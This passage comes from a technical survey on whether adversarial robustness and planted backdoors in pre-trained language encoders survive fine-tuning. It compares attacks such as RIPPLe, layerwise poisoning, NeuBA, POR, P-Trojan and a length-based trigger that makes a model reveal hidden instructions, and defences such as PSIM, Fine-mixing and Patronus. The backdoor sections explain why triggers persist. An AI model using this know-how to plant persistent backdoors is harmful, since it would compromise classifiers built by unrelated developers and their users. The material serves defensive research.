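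L_adv and L are the expected losses with and without an attack, and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. S, the adversarial sensitivity score, is the largest shift an attacker can cause in an input's vector, averaged over n sample inputs. The result holds with a probability of at least 1 − ρ if the samples are independent, the loss never exceeds C₂, and the loss changes at most C₁ times as fast as the head's outputs.

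A developer can compute S from unlabelled inputs before training a head, so it is an easy first check on a published encoder. Smaller weights in the head also seem to lower the bound, and Nern and colleagues found that penalising large ones cut the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 in one test. But a smaller rise in loss doesn't always mean that fewer attacks succeed, because halving all of a head's weights and constants usually shrinks the rise without changing any predicted label. The margin condition isn't affected by such rescaling, so it is the better guide to whether an attack will succeed.

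### Frozen and retrained encoders in image tests

Nern and colleagues tested their results only on images. They took two published adversarially trained models, one trained on CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 kinds of object) and the other on ImageNet (larger pictures of 1,000 kinds). They adapted each to three new tasks with ordinary training, either fitting only a new head or retraining all the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

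| Upstream data | New task | Head only, clean | Head only, attacked | All weights, clean | All weights, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 94.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 | 56.2 | 95.1 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 90.1 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 15.8 | 98.6 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 63.5 |
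| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 | 85.3 | 93.9 | 85.8 |

For the CIFAR-100 model, retraining all the weights raised clean accuracy by 11 to 23 points but removed nearly all the robustness on two of the three tasks. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen the less robust version for all three tasks.

The ImageNet results show that freezing the encoder is no guarantee either. The model was stable on ImageNet pictures, with a sensitivity score of 1.27. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which the researchers had enlarged to fit, the score was 15.7 and 53.2. The encoder had learned to resist attacks on one kind of input and did not resist them on another. By analogy, an encoder that gives stable vectors for film reviews may give unstable ones for company reports. (The researchers allowed much smaller changes to the pixels in the ImageNet tests, so the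 two halves of the table aren't comparable.)

With the frozen CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures withstood the attack, but only 13.4 per cent met the margin condition. All the pictures that met it kept their labels. Even these pictures have no strict guarantee, because the researchers estimated the largest possible shift by running an attack, which can miss the worst case.

When a developer retrains the encoder, the theorem still applies to the new encoder, but measurements on the old one no longer settle anything. Let g̃ be the retrained encoder and d(x) = g̃(x) − g(x) the drift in the vector for x. Then

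‖g̃(x′) − g̃(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ + ‖d(x′) − d(x)‖

The upstream publisher can vouch only for the first term on the right. In the earlier example, an edit that moved the vector by 0.4 was safe. If the drifts of x and x′ differ by 0.3, the same edit may move the vector by 0.7, and the guarantee no longer holds. The second term can be large. For the CIFAR-100 model, full retraining on CIFAR-10 raised the sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93.

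### Small perturbations and whole words

Publishers of robust language models often train them against small changes to the embeddings, because gradients make such changes easy to find. An attacker who replaces "contrived" with "engineered" swaps one stored vector for another, which is a much larger change. An encoder that is stable under every small perturbation can therefore still change its output sharply when a word is replaced with a synonym. A misspelling can even alter the number of tokens, so the old and new vectors no longer correspond one to one.

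The margin condition covers word substitutions, since it places no limit on how x becomes x′. The difficulty is finding the largest shift over all the texts an attacker could write. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* puts the average number of synonym combinations at 6.5⁴, or about 1,800, for a short sentence in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A developer could check all of those, but not the 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴, that the paper gives for an average IMDB film review.

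Robustness to small perturbations partly carries over to word substitutions. Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa against small changes to its embeddings and then attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 40.2 to 44.0 per cent on film reviews, from 42.9 to 47.7 per cent on news articles, and from 28.2 to 39.0 per cent on yes/no questions. On the film reviews, TextFooler still succeeded against 53 per cent of the texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

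### Adversarial pre-training

The closest evidence on text that an upstream gain can outlast ordinary fine-tuning comes from Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. Their method, ALUM, adds a term to the usual training loss:

loss(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here x is the embeddings of a text, y is the missing words the model must guess, and δ is a small change to the embeddings. The second term penalises the model if δ alters its predictions, whether or not they were correct. At each step the program estimates the worst δ from one gradient calculation and then updates the weights. δ changed each coordinate by at most 0.00001.

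Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT for a million steps, using the extra adversarial term in the second half. Since adversarial steps take longer, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. They then fine-tuned all the models without adversarial training. MNLI and ANLI both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and people wrote the ANLI examples to cause errors in earlier models. SQuAD tests question answering rather than classification, and its adversarial version adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The scores are accuracy for MNLI and ANLI, and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for both versions of SQuAD.

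| Pre-training | MNLI | ANLI | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.5 | 47.4 | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0 | 47.8 | 89.6 | 56.2 |
| Adversarial in the second half | 85.8 | 50.1 | 90.8 | 60.4 |

Compared with the longer ordinary pre-training, ALUM gained 2.3 points on ANLI and 4.2 on adversarial SQuAD, but only 0.8 and 1.2 on the ordinary versions of these tasks. Some benefit of ALUM therefore survived a round of fine-tuning, and it was larger on the difficult examples. This benefit may not be robustness in the sense used for classifiers, because the test examples were fixed and nobody searched for inputs that would fool the finished models. A model that understood language better in general would also do better on these examples. The study included no word-substitution attacks.

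*SCAT* (2023) uses attacks closer to those that matter for classifiers. It creates adversarial examples by replacing tokens, without using labels, and trains the encoder to give a text and its altered version similar vectors, which directly reduces the shift in the margin condition. It significantly improved the robustness of pre-trained language models on two text classification datasets under two attacks.

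More recent work also tries to make a robust encoder that others can reuse. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applied adversarial training to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Without task-specific training, the encoder then classified attacked texts more accurately, though the study left out attacks that replace whole tokens. Because the encoder was not fine-tuned again, this result doesn't show whether its robustness would survive fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, a single encoder that stays robust across many downstream tasks, but for images.

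### RIFT and what the pre-trained model knew

A developer can also change the fine-tuning so that the model keeps more of what it started with. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* argues that adversarial training makes a model forget even more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because attacked texts look unlike the pre-training data and training on them takes longer. Its remedy is Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which aims to maximise

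I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

S is the vector from the model being fine-tuned, T is the vector from a frozen copy of the pre-trained model, and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards values of S that predict the label. The second rewards values of S that still reveal T among texts with the same label. Without the restriction to texts with the same label, the method would also push those texts apart across the whole space, which would make classification harder.

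Neither quantity is easy to compute, so the training program uses substitutes. It takes a group of texts with the same label and looks for the mixture of synonyms that most changes the model's prediction for each text. It then adjusts the weights to do three things:

- label the original text correctly;
- give the original and attacked versions similar predictions;
- make the new vector of each attacked text match the pre-trained vector of its own original better than those of the other texts in the group.

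The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB reviews and attacked 1,000 of the reviews with PWWS and a genetic algorithm, which both substitute synonyms. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Fine-tuning method | BERT, genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial | 74.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
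| Adversarial, with weights pulled towards the pre-trained ones | 73.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| RIFT | 77.2 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

RIFT performed best in every column, but adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. For BERT under the genetic attack, adversarial training added 36.7 points and RIFT only another 2.4. Keeping the weights close to their starting values had mixed effects, which supports the researchers' view that distance between weights is a poor measure of what a model has forgotten.

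Adversarial training also seems to have lowered clean accuracy. BERT scored 78.3 per cent with RIFT, against 90.9 per cent for the ordinary BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked on the same dataset. RIFT did not cause this loss, since BERT scored 78.1 per cent with adversarial training alone.

RIFT's extra gain also might not come from remembering what the model learned in pre-training. The third part of its training pairs the vector of an attacked text with the pre-trained vector of the unaltered text. This teaches the model to ignore synonym changes, and might do so even if the pre-trained vectors contained no special knowledge. Repeating the experiment with vectors from a much weaker encoder would help separate the two effects.

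RIFT started from ordinary BERT and RoBERTa, which had not been adversarially trained. The same procedure could use a robust f1 as the frozen copy and reward the analyst's model for staying close to it. That would be a natural way to preserve robustness along a fine-tuning chain, but RIFT didn't test it.

### ROSE and selective updates

In *ROSE*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) kept the ordinary classification loss but restricted which weights could change at each step. They assume that some updates teach the model useful patterns and others superficial ones, and they use their method, Robust Selective Fine-Tuning, to try to block the superficial updates.

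One version passes each text through the model twice with different dropout. It measures the difference between the two predictions and calculates how strongly each parameter affects that difference. It then updates only the least sensitive parameters, such as the lowest 60 per cent, in that step.

A second version computes the ratio of each parameter's current gradient to its recent average and blocks updates to the parameters with the most unusual ratios. The combined version averages the two decisions, so a parameter that passes only one test receives half an update.

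The researchers tested ROSE on four tasks from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered with 14 attack methods and checked by people. For the base version of RoBERTa, the combined method raised average accuracy on the altered texts from 24.8 to 41.1 per cent and lowered average accuracy on unaltered texts by only about 0.3 points. FreeLB, an adversarial training method, reached 37.1 per cent on the altered texts. For the large version, ROSE raised accuracy on the altered texts from 55.4 to 64.3 per cent.

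The choice of weights to protect seems to matter more than the number protected. Child-Tuning also blocks some updates, choosing those that matter least for the task, but with the base model it scored 22.6 per cent on the altered texts, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

AdvGLUE's texts were fixed before the experiment, so the results measure resistance to replayed attacks. Each of the four tasks has two labels, so 41.1 per cent is lower than guessing would score. This is possible because the benchmark contains texts chosen for having fooled other models. An attacker who searched for texts that fool the ROSE model itself might succeed considerably more often.

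ROSE also started from ordinary RoBERTa. If f1 were already robust, blocking risky updates would leave more of its weights intact, and perhaps more of its robustness. But the method measures risk by the model's response to dropout and by sudden changes in gradients, and neither test identifies the weights that f1's resistance to synonyms depends on.

### Adapters and prompts

Adapters are small trainable modules that a developer inserts between the frozen layers of an encoder. The margin condition doesn't apply to them because it requires a frozen function g, and adapters change the vectors that reach the head even though the original weights stay fixed. A developer can remove the adapter and recover the upstream model exactly, which is useful for other tasks but doesn't make the adapted classifier robust. LoRA has the same limitation.

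Prompt-based tuning, in which the model fills in a blank in an added sentence, changes all the weights but avoids the random head. Raman and colleagues reported that accuracy on yes/no questions under TextFooler rose from 28.2 to 42.9 per cent, but only about half of this gain came from the change of method. Accuracy was 35.9 per cent with one added sentence, and the rest of the gain came from averaging the model's answers over four different sentences, which makes the classifier harder to fool but does not preserve any robustness from the upstream model.

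The words that stand for the labels in the blank hardly affect accuracy under attack, which was 42.1 per cent with the names "jack" and "john" in place of meaningful answers.

Adversarial training also improved the robustness of models tuned with prompts, and on two of three tasks it helped them more than models with a standard head. On film reviews, it raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 6.9 points with prompts and 3.8 points with a standard head. On news articles, the gains were 11.2 and 4.8 points. On yes/no questions, the gain was slightly smaller with prompts, at 9.3 points compared with 10.8. A model that keeps more of its pre-training may therefore be easier to make robust.

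The method has a practical drawback for fine-tuning chains because it needs the part of the model that guesses missing words, which developers normally discard when they build a classifier. An analyst could easily use prompts with a bare encoder such as f0, but usually not with a published classifier such as f1.

Another option is to keep the defence outside the classifier, where fine-tuning can't remove it. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes ATINTER, a model that rewrites incoming texts to remove adversarial changes. The researchers trained it to protect a BERT classifier of film reviews, then placed it in front of three other classifiers without retraining. Accuracy under TextFooler rose by an average of 16.6 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. All the classifiers used the same dataset, so the test doesn't show whether ATINTER would work after a change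 of task.

### Robustness kept and robustness created

A robust downstream model may get its robustness from the upstream model, from its own last round of training, or from both. Four models are enough to distinguish these cases. The researcher takes an ordinary and a robust upstream model with the same amount of training, and fine-tunes each one once with adversarial examples and once without. The figures below are invented accuracies under attack.

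| Upstream model | Ordinary last round | Adversarial last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 45% |
| Robust | 26% | 47% |

The left-hand column shows that 6 points of the upstream model's robustness survive. The top row shows that adversarial training at the last step adds 25 points. The right-hand column shows that starting from the robust upstream model adds only 2 points if the developer is going to use adversarial training anyway. The comparison is fair only if the attacks search against each finished model and the models have similar clean accuracy.

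Each published study fills in only part of this table. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial pre-training, each followed by an ordinary last round of fine-tuning, so their results measure whether robustness survives, though on fixed examples. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning after adversarial pre-training improved the large version of RoBERTa by another 1.1 points on ANLI, but they did not report results for that model with adversarial fine-tuning alone. The studies of RIFT, ROSE, and Raman and colleagues' method started only from ordinary models, so all the robustness they report beyond ordinary fine-tuning depends on the last round. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* used adversarial examples at every stage of its three-stage sequence, so its results can't separate the effect of upstream training from that of the last round.

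The image tests by Nern and colleagues did not include an ordinary upstream model for comparison. The ImageNet model scored 0 per cent on attacked Fashion-MNIST pictures with its encoder frozen and 63.5 per cent after full retraining, so the encoder had no stability on those pictures for retraining to preserve. The retraining may have created the stability, or adapted what the encoder had learned on ImageNet to a new kind of picture. Retraining and attacking an ordinary ImageNet model in the same way would show how much the upstream adversarial training contributed.

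No published study appears to have followed a robust text classifier through two or more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. The drift inequality gives only a worst case. If each round can add 0.3 to the shift that an edit causes, an edit that moved the upstream vector by 0.4 may move the fine-tuned vector by 0.7 after one round and 1.0 after two. With weights 4 apart, a shift of 1.0 could lower the margin by 4.0, twice its original size. The real loss could be far smaller, because drift in one round may cancel drift in another and training may widen the margin. Measuring the shift, the margin and the attack success rate after every round would show which of these happens.

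## Backdoors planted upstream that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may erode the robustness that the publisher of f1 wanted to pass on, but a backdoor often survives, so a trigger such as a meaningless string of letters still produces the planted result. The backdoor is stored in the weights and is different from malicious code in a model file, which can run as soon as a user loads the file.

### Planted triggers and natural weaknesses

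Unlike ordinary adversarial weaknesses, a backdoor is planted deliberately, and its trigger works on almost any text. The person who planted it therefore doesn't have to search for new edits for every review, as an attacker using TextFooler does. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives the example of a review that complains about a "lifeless movie". A poisoned BERT classifier gave the review a 0.10 per cent probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to nearly 100 per cent.

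Accuracy tests don't reveal backdoors or vulnerability to an attacker's edits, because they use ordinary texts without those edits or the backdoor's trigger. In tests by Kurita and colleagues, one poisoned classifier labelled 93.1 per cent of ordinary film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for an unpoisoned one.

It can be hard to tell a backdoor from a natural weakness, even after somebody notices odd behaviour. An unconfirmed post on Hugging Face's forum alleges that a public toxicity classifier contains a backdoor, because toxic comments with certain repetitive phrasing evade it but not most other models. This pattern could come from a planted trigger or from a quirk in the training data.

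### Why clean data leaves a trigger alone

When a user fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean reviews, the trigger almost never appears, so the model doesn't learn to classify triggered texts correctly. The trigger's embedding hardly changes, like that of any word absent from the fine-tuning data. A common word such as "the" would make a poor trigger because it would set off the backdoor in ordinary texts, and clean training would soon overwrite the association.

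The rest of the encoder does change, which can weaken the backdoor indirectly. Let L_P be the model's error on triggered texts, measured against the attacker's chosen label, so that a low L_P means a working backdoor. Let L_FT be the ordinary training error. Kurita and colleagues show that one step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes L_P by about

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step hardly affects the backdoor. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor weakens.

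Suppose the product of the gradients stays at −10 and the model initially gives the attacker's label a probability of nearly 1. At a learning rate of 0.00002, 1,000 steps raise L_P by 0.2 and lower that probability to about 0.82 (e to the power −0.2). At a learning rate of 0.0001, the same number of steps raises L_P by 1.0 and lowers the probability to about 0.37. This is below one half, so the trigger no longer works if the classifier has only two labels. Real gradients change from step to step, but the example shows how much the user's learning rate can affect whether the backdoor survives.

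Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers it affects. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers considerably and its first layers very little. The usual explanation is that the first layers hold general knowledge of language that most tasks can use unchanged, while the upper layers adapt to the task. Earlier attacks computed their training error from the top layer's output, so they mostly altered the upper layers, which later fine-tuning would change again. A backdoor that also affects the first layers should last longer.

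### Early attacks on BERT

Kurita and colleagues tested backdoors in classifiers of sentiment, toxic comments and spam. The attacker wanted triggered texts to be labelled "positive", "non-toxic" or "not spam", as someone trying to evade a filter would. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the user's task but not the training settings, such as the learning rate. In some tests the attacker also had the user's dataset, and in others only a dataset for a similar task, such as IMDB reviews instead of the shorter film reviews in SST-2.

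They compared two attacks. BadNet trains the model on a mixture of ordinary and triggered texts. RIPPLe also tries to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and the user's later training. The user then fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on clean SST-2 reviews for three passes at a learning rate of 0.00002. The flip rate in the table is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the classifier labels positive. The classifier would have got some of these reviews wrong anyway, so the baseline is the 4.2 per cent flip rate of an unpoisoned model, whose clean accuracy was 92.9 per cent.

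| Attacker's data | BadNet, flip rate (%) | BadNet, clean accuracy (%) | RIPPLe, flip rate (%) | RIPPLe, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 93.1 |
| IMDB | 14.5 | 83.1 | 99.8 | 92.7 |
| Yelp | 100 | 90.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Amazon | 100 | 91.4 | 100 | 92.2 |

At this learning rate, a backdoor needed no special design to survive, since even BadNet worked perfectly in three of the four tests. RIPPLe's main advantage was that it reduced clean accuracy less, which would give a user less reason for suspicion.

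Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the earlier rate. They also tested their own attack, which trains every layer, not just the top one, to respond to the trigger. The attacker's label here was "negative". The table gives flip rates in per cent.

| User's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
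| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

The higher learning rate erased most of the effect of BadNet and RIPPLe. The layerwise attack kept about half its effect on SST-2 but very little on IMDB when the attacker had access only to SST-2. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points, which a user who knows BERT's usual accuracy might notice. Li and colleagues describe their backdoors as hard to erase, which is true only compared with the earlier ones.

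Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on more than the learning rate. In a spam test, the same researchers used a rate of 0.00005, the one in Hugging Face's fine-tuning example. When attacker and user both had the Lingspam dataset, BadNet still flipped 82.1 per cent of triggered messages and RIPPLe 85.2 per cent. The layerwise attack did no better, at 81.2 per cent.

These attackers all had to know the user's task because they needed a target label. If an analyst fine-tunes a poisoned sentiment classifier to sort company reports into four topics, the label "positive" disappears along with the head that produced it.

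### Backdoors in the encoder's vectors

An attacker can avoid this difficulty by linking the trigger to a vector. In an encoder f0 with this kind of backdoor, any text that contains the trigger gets nearly the same vector v, whatever else it says. If a user freezes the encoder and trains a head with weights W and constants b, every triggered text gets the scores

softmax(Wv + b)

which don't depend on the rest of the text. So all triggered texts get the same label, in any task. The attacker doesn't choose this label, because it depends on the user's head, but can plant several triggers with different vectors so that at least one is likely to produce a useful label. If the user retrains the encoder, the vector drifts away from v, and the trigger keeps its effect as long as the drift doesn't carry triggered texts across a boundary between labels.

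*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a trigger changes the vector BERT produces for a text. The vectors of a text with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in an unpoisoned BERT and 0.08 in a poisoned one. In the poisoned model, different texts containing the trigger had vectors with a similarity of 0.99 to one another, so the vectors depended almost entirely on the trigger.

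They then fine-tuned poisoned BERT encoders on nine tasks. The poisoned models came from two existing attacks, NeuBA and two versions of POR. In both attacks, the attacker controls the pre-training but knows nothing about the user's data or settings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent without any defence.

| Task | Unpoisoned | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 8.0 | 75.9 | 100 | 99.6 |
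| IMDB, film reviews | 9.3 | 11.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| OLID, offensive posts | 30.9 | 87.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter posts | 7.4 | 26.9 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Enron, spam | 0.4 | 31.5 | 58.6 | 35.4 |
| Lingspam, spam | 4.1 | 40.9 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| SST-5, five grades of sentiment | 25.3 | 74.5 | 100 | 100 |
| AG News, topics | 5.6 | 34.8 | 78.0 | 91.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1 | 23.8 | 80.1 | 95.4 |

The average over the nine tasks is about 90 per cent for both versions of POR, 45 per cent for NeuBA and 11 per cent for the unpoisoned model. One poisoned encoder can therefore compromise spam, news and sentiment classifiers built by unrelated developers. But the backdoors do not always survive fine-tuning. NeuBA had almost no effect on IMDB, though it worked well on the shorter reviews of SST-2, and both attacks were much weaker on Enron e-mails. Long texts may dilute the trigger, which the researchers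 inserted three times regardless of the text's length.

The experiment covers only the step from f0 to f1. A user further down the chain inherits whatever is left after several rounds.

### SST-2 backdoors after two more rounds

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tracked backdoors through successive rounds of fine-tuning. They used SST-2 to plant the backdoors in small generative language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In most attacks, the trigger made the model reply that it could not answer, instead of naming the wrong sentiment. The user first fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 reviews, and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean SST-2 reviews.

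The paper that introduced P-Trojan compares it with three other attacks. BadNet uses a fixed string of rare tokens as its trigger, and BadNet-CE uses a string chosen to work well when the backdoor is planted. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly. P-Trojan chooses a trigger for which the backdoor and clean training push the model in similar directions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at release and after the first and second rounds of fine-tuning.

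| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 87 → 4 → 2 | 46 → 0 → 0 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 77 → 29 | 100 → 4 → 17 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 53 → 54 → 52 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the two BadNet attacks, though some of that effect disappeared only after a second round. A backdoor that survives the step from f1 to f2 may therefore still fade in the step to f3. BadEdit seems to persist, but its success rate stayed near 50 per cent after release. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels rather than a refusal, an unpoisoned model might give that answer about as often. The researchers report no baseline for an unpoisoned model.

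P-Trojan's near-perfect survival depends partly on the clean SST-2 reviews in the second round of fine-tuning. When Cui and colleagues left these out, the attack's success rate on the larger Qwen model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88 to 81 per cent. Freezing some of the weights instead kept the attack's success rate at 100 per cent and SST-2 accuracy at 95 per cent, but the model then solved only 9.8 per cent of the programming problems. So a user who tries to preserve an earlier skill may also preserve the backdoor.

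The first round, on clean SST-2, is closer to the best case for P-Trojan because the attack tuned its trigger to fit that dataset's gradients, although the P-Trojan paper presents this round as the worst case for the attacker. P-Trojan also survived further training on SST-5, but that dataset grades the same collection of film reviews. Reversing the order, with programming and mathematics first, is a stronger test, and the attack's success rate was still 99 per cent afterwards.

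The gradients only partly explain the result. For BadNet on the smallest model, the clean and backdoor gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and attack success fell from 100 to 70 per cent in the first round. For P-Trojan, the similarity was 0.60 and success stayed at 100 per cent. But 0.20 is still positive, so by the formula given earlier, clean training should slightly strengthen BadNet. The formula covers only one small step, and Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the last layer's outputs, not over all the weights.

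### A trigger made of length

Rare triggers can't be the only reason backdoors survive. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so a text with no strange words sets off the backdoor once it passes a certain number of tokens. They planted such a backdoor in a generative model, which then revealed its hidden instructions when given long inputs. After they fine-tuned the model on AG News, the attack's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. Accuracy on AG News was 91.55 per cent, against 91.68 per cent for a model with no backdoor, so a user checking accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

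Ordinary texts can be long enough to meet such a condition, and training on them with correct labels teaches the model to ignore it. In a separate test with a classifier, the researchers added 100 clean texts that met the length condition to the data used for planting. The backdoor's success rate fell to 78.1 per cent when it required one exact length, but was still 94.9 per cent when any length above a threshold could trigger it. This suggests that broad triggers tolerate some contradictory examples, though the test covered planting, not later fine-tuning. The 40 per cent figure is also for leaked instructions, so it doesn't show how often a length trigger would still flip a label after a change of task.

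### LoRA and the PSIM filter

LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods leave most of the upstream weights unchanged, so more of a backdoor survives. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned BERT using IMDB and then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 reviews. With a rare word as the trigger, the attack success rate was 77.6 per cent after full fine-tuning and 99.7 per cent after LoRA. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the rates were 68.2 and 100 per cent respectively. For a LLaMA model poisoned with the same sentence, full fine-tuning cut the rate to 14.2 per cent, while LoRA left it close to 100. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA hardly affects a classifier's resistance to synonym attacks, so the choice of fine-tuning method may matter much more for backdoors than for natural weaknesses.

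The same researchers propose a filter called PSIM. The user makes a second copy of the suspect model and fine-tunes it, with a parameter-efficient method, on clean texts with random labels. These labels teach the copy nothing useful, so its confidence on ordinary texts drops. But the training hardly weakens the trigger's effect, so the copy's confidence stays very high on any text that contains the trigger. The user runs each incoming text through the copy and rejects those with extreme confidence scores.

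For the LoRA classifiers, PSIM cut the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 7.9 per cent for the rare word and from 100 to 17.8 per cent for the sentence. Clean accuracy fell by 2 points in the first case and 6 in the second, because the filter also rejects some clean texts. PSIM needs the suspect model's weights and a set of clean texts from the task. It also slows classification, since every text passes through two models. The backdoor stays in the weights, so anyone who fine-tunes the classifier further will inherit it.

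### Mixing in trusted weights

Fine-mixing removes much of the backdoor from the weights themselves. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, consider a user who has downloaded a suspect classifier, can get the original BERT from a trusted source, and has only 64 clean labelled examples. The method builds a new set of weights:

w_mixed = m × w_suspect + (1 − m) × w_original

Here m is 1 or 0 for each weight, chosen at random. The user then fine-tunes the mixture on the 64 examples. In one test the method worked best when about a fifth of the weights came from the suspect model. The backdoor probably depends on many weights working together, so random replacement disrupts it. The few clean examples are enough to restore most of the accuracy.

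A second step deals with the embeddings, since 64 examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. The program scores each word by measuring how much its embedding differs from the original and dividing that by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text. A rare word whose embedding has changed a lot gets a high score. In one poisoned model, the trigger scored 0.44 and all other words scored less than 0.1. The program then restores the original embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words.

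The table gives average percentages over seven attacks on finished sentiment classifiers. The last column shows the accuracy of the original BERT fine-tuned on the 64 examples alone.

| Data | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples | After Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy before | After Fine-mixing | Original BERT, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 16.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
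| IMDB | 100 | 100 | 17.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 69.5 |
| Amazon | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on so few examples had no effect on the backdoor, while Fine-mixing removed most of it and lowered accuracy by about two points. Fine-mixing also reduced the success rate of the layerwise attack on SST-2 to 15.8 per cent. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word, Fine-mixing cut the success rate from 97.5 to 22.1 per cent, while three methods that look for suspicious words or texts left it above 90 per cent.

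Some backdoors succeeded more often than the averages suggest. One rare-word backdoor still worked 66 per cent of the time on IMDB. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to recognise duplicates, a trigger sentence still worked 88.7 per cent of the time. More clean data reduced that rate to 46.3 per cent with 128 examples and 37.8 per cent with 512, which is still too high for a classifier that someone has reason to attack.

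Fine-mixing works only if the user knows the suspect model's true ancestor and can trust it. The original f0 supplies clean weights if the backdoor was planted in f1, but if it was planted in f0, as with NeuBA and POR, mixing in f0's weights restores the backdoor.

### Searching for triggers with Patronus

Patronus works without a trusted ancestor. Fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a trigger but can't change the trigger itself, so Patronus searches for words that, when inserted into many different texts, move all the texts' vectors to one place far from where they started. It keeps a candidate word only if the similarity between a text's vectors with and without the word is below 0.4 and the similarity among the vectors of different texts containing the word is above 0.9. The search requires full access to the encoder's weights and a small set of clean, unlabeled texts.

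Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 poisoned models of eight types, and it found at least one trigger in all but one. It flagged none of 15 unpoisoned models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. Patronus's most thorough search found 99 to 100 per cent of single-token triggers, but only 77 to 86 per cent of whole-word triggers, which the tokenizer may split into several pieces. This search took about 25 minutes to an hour per model.

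A user who has found the triggers can block texts that contain them. But only about half of the words that Patronus flagged were ones the attacker had planted, so the filter would also block some innocent texts. The alternative is to retrain the model, for which the researchers offer two methods:

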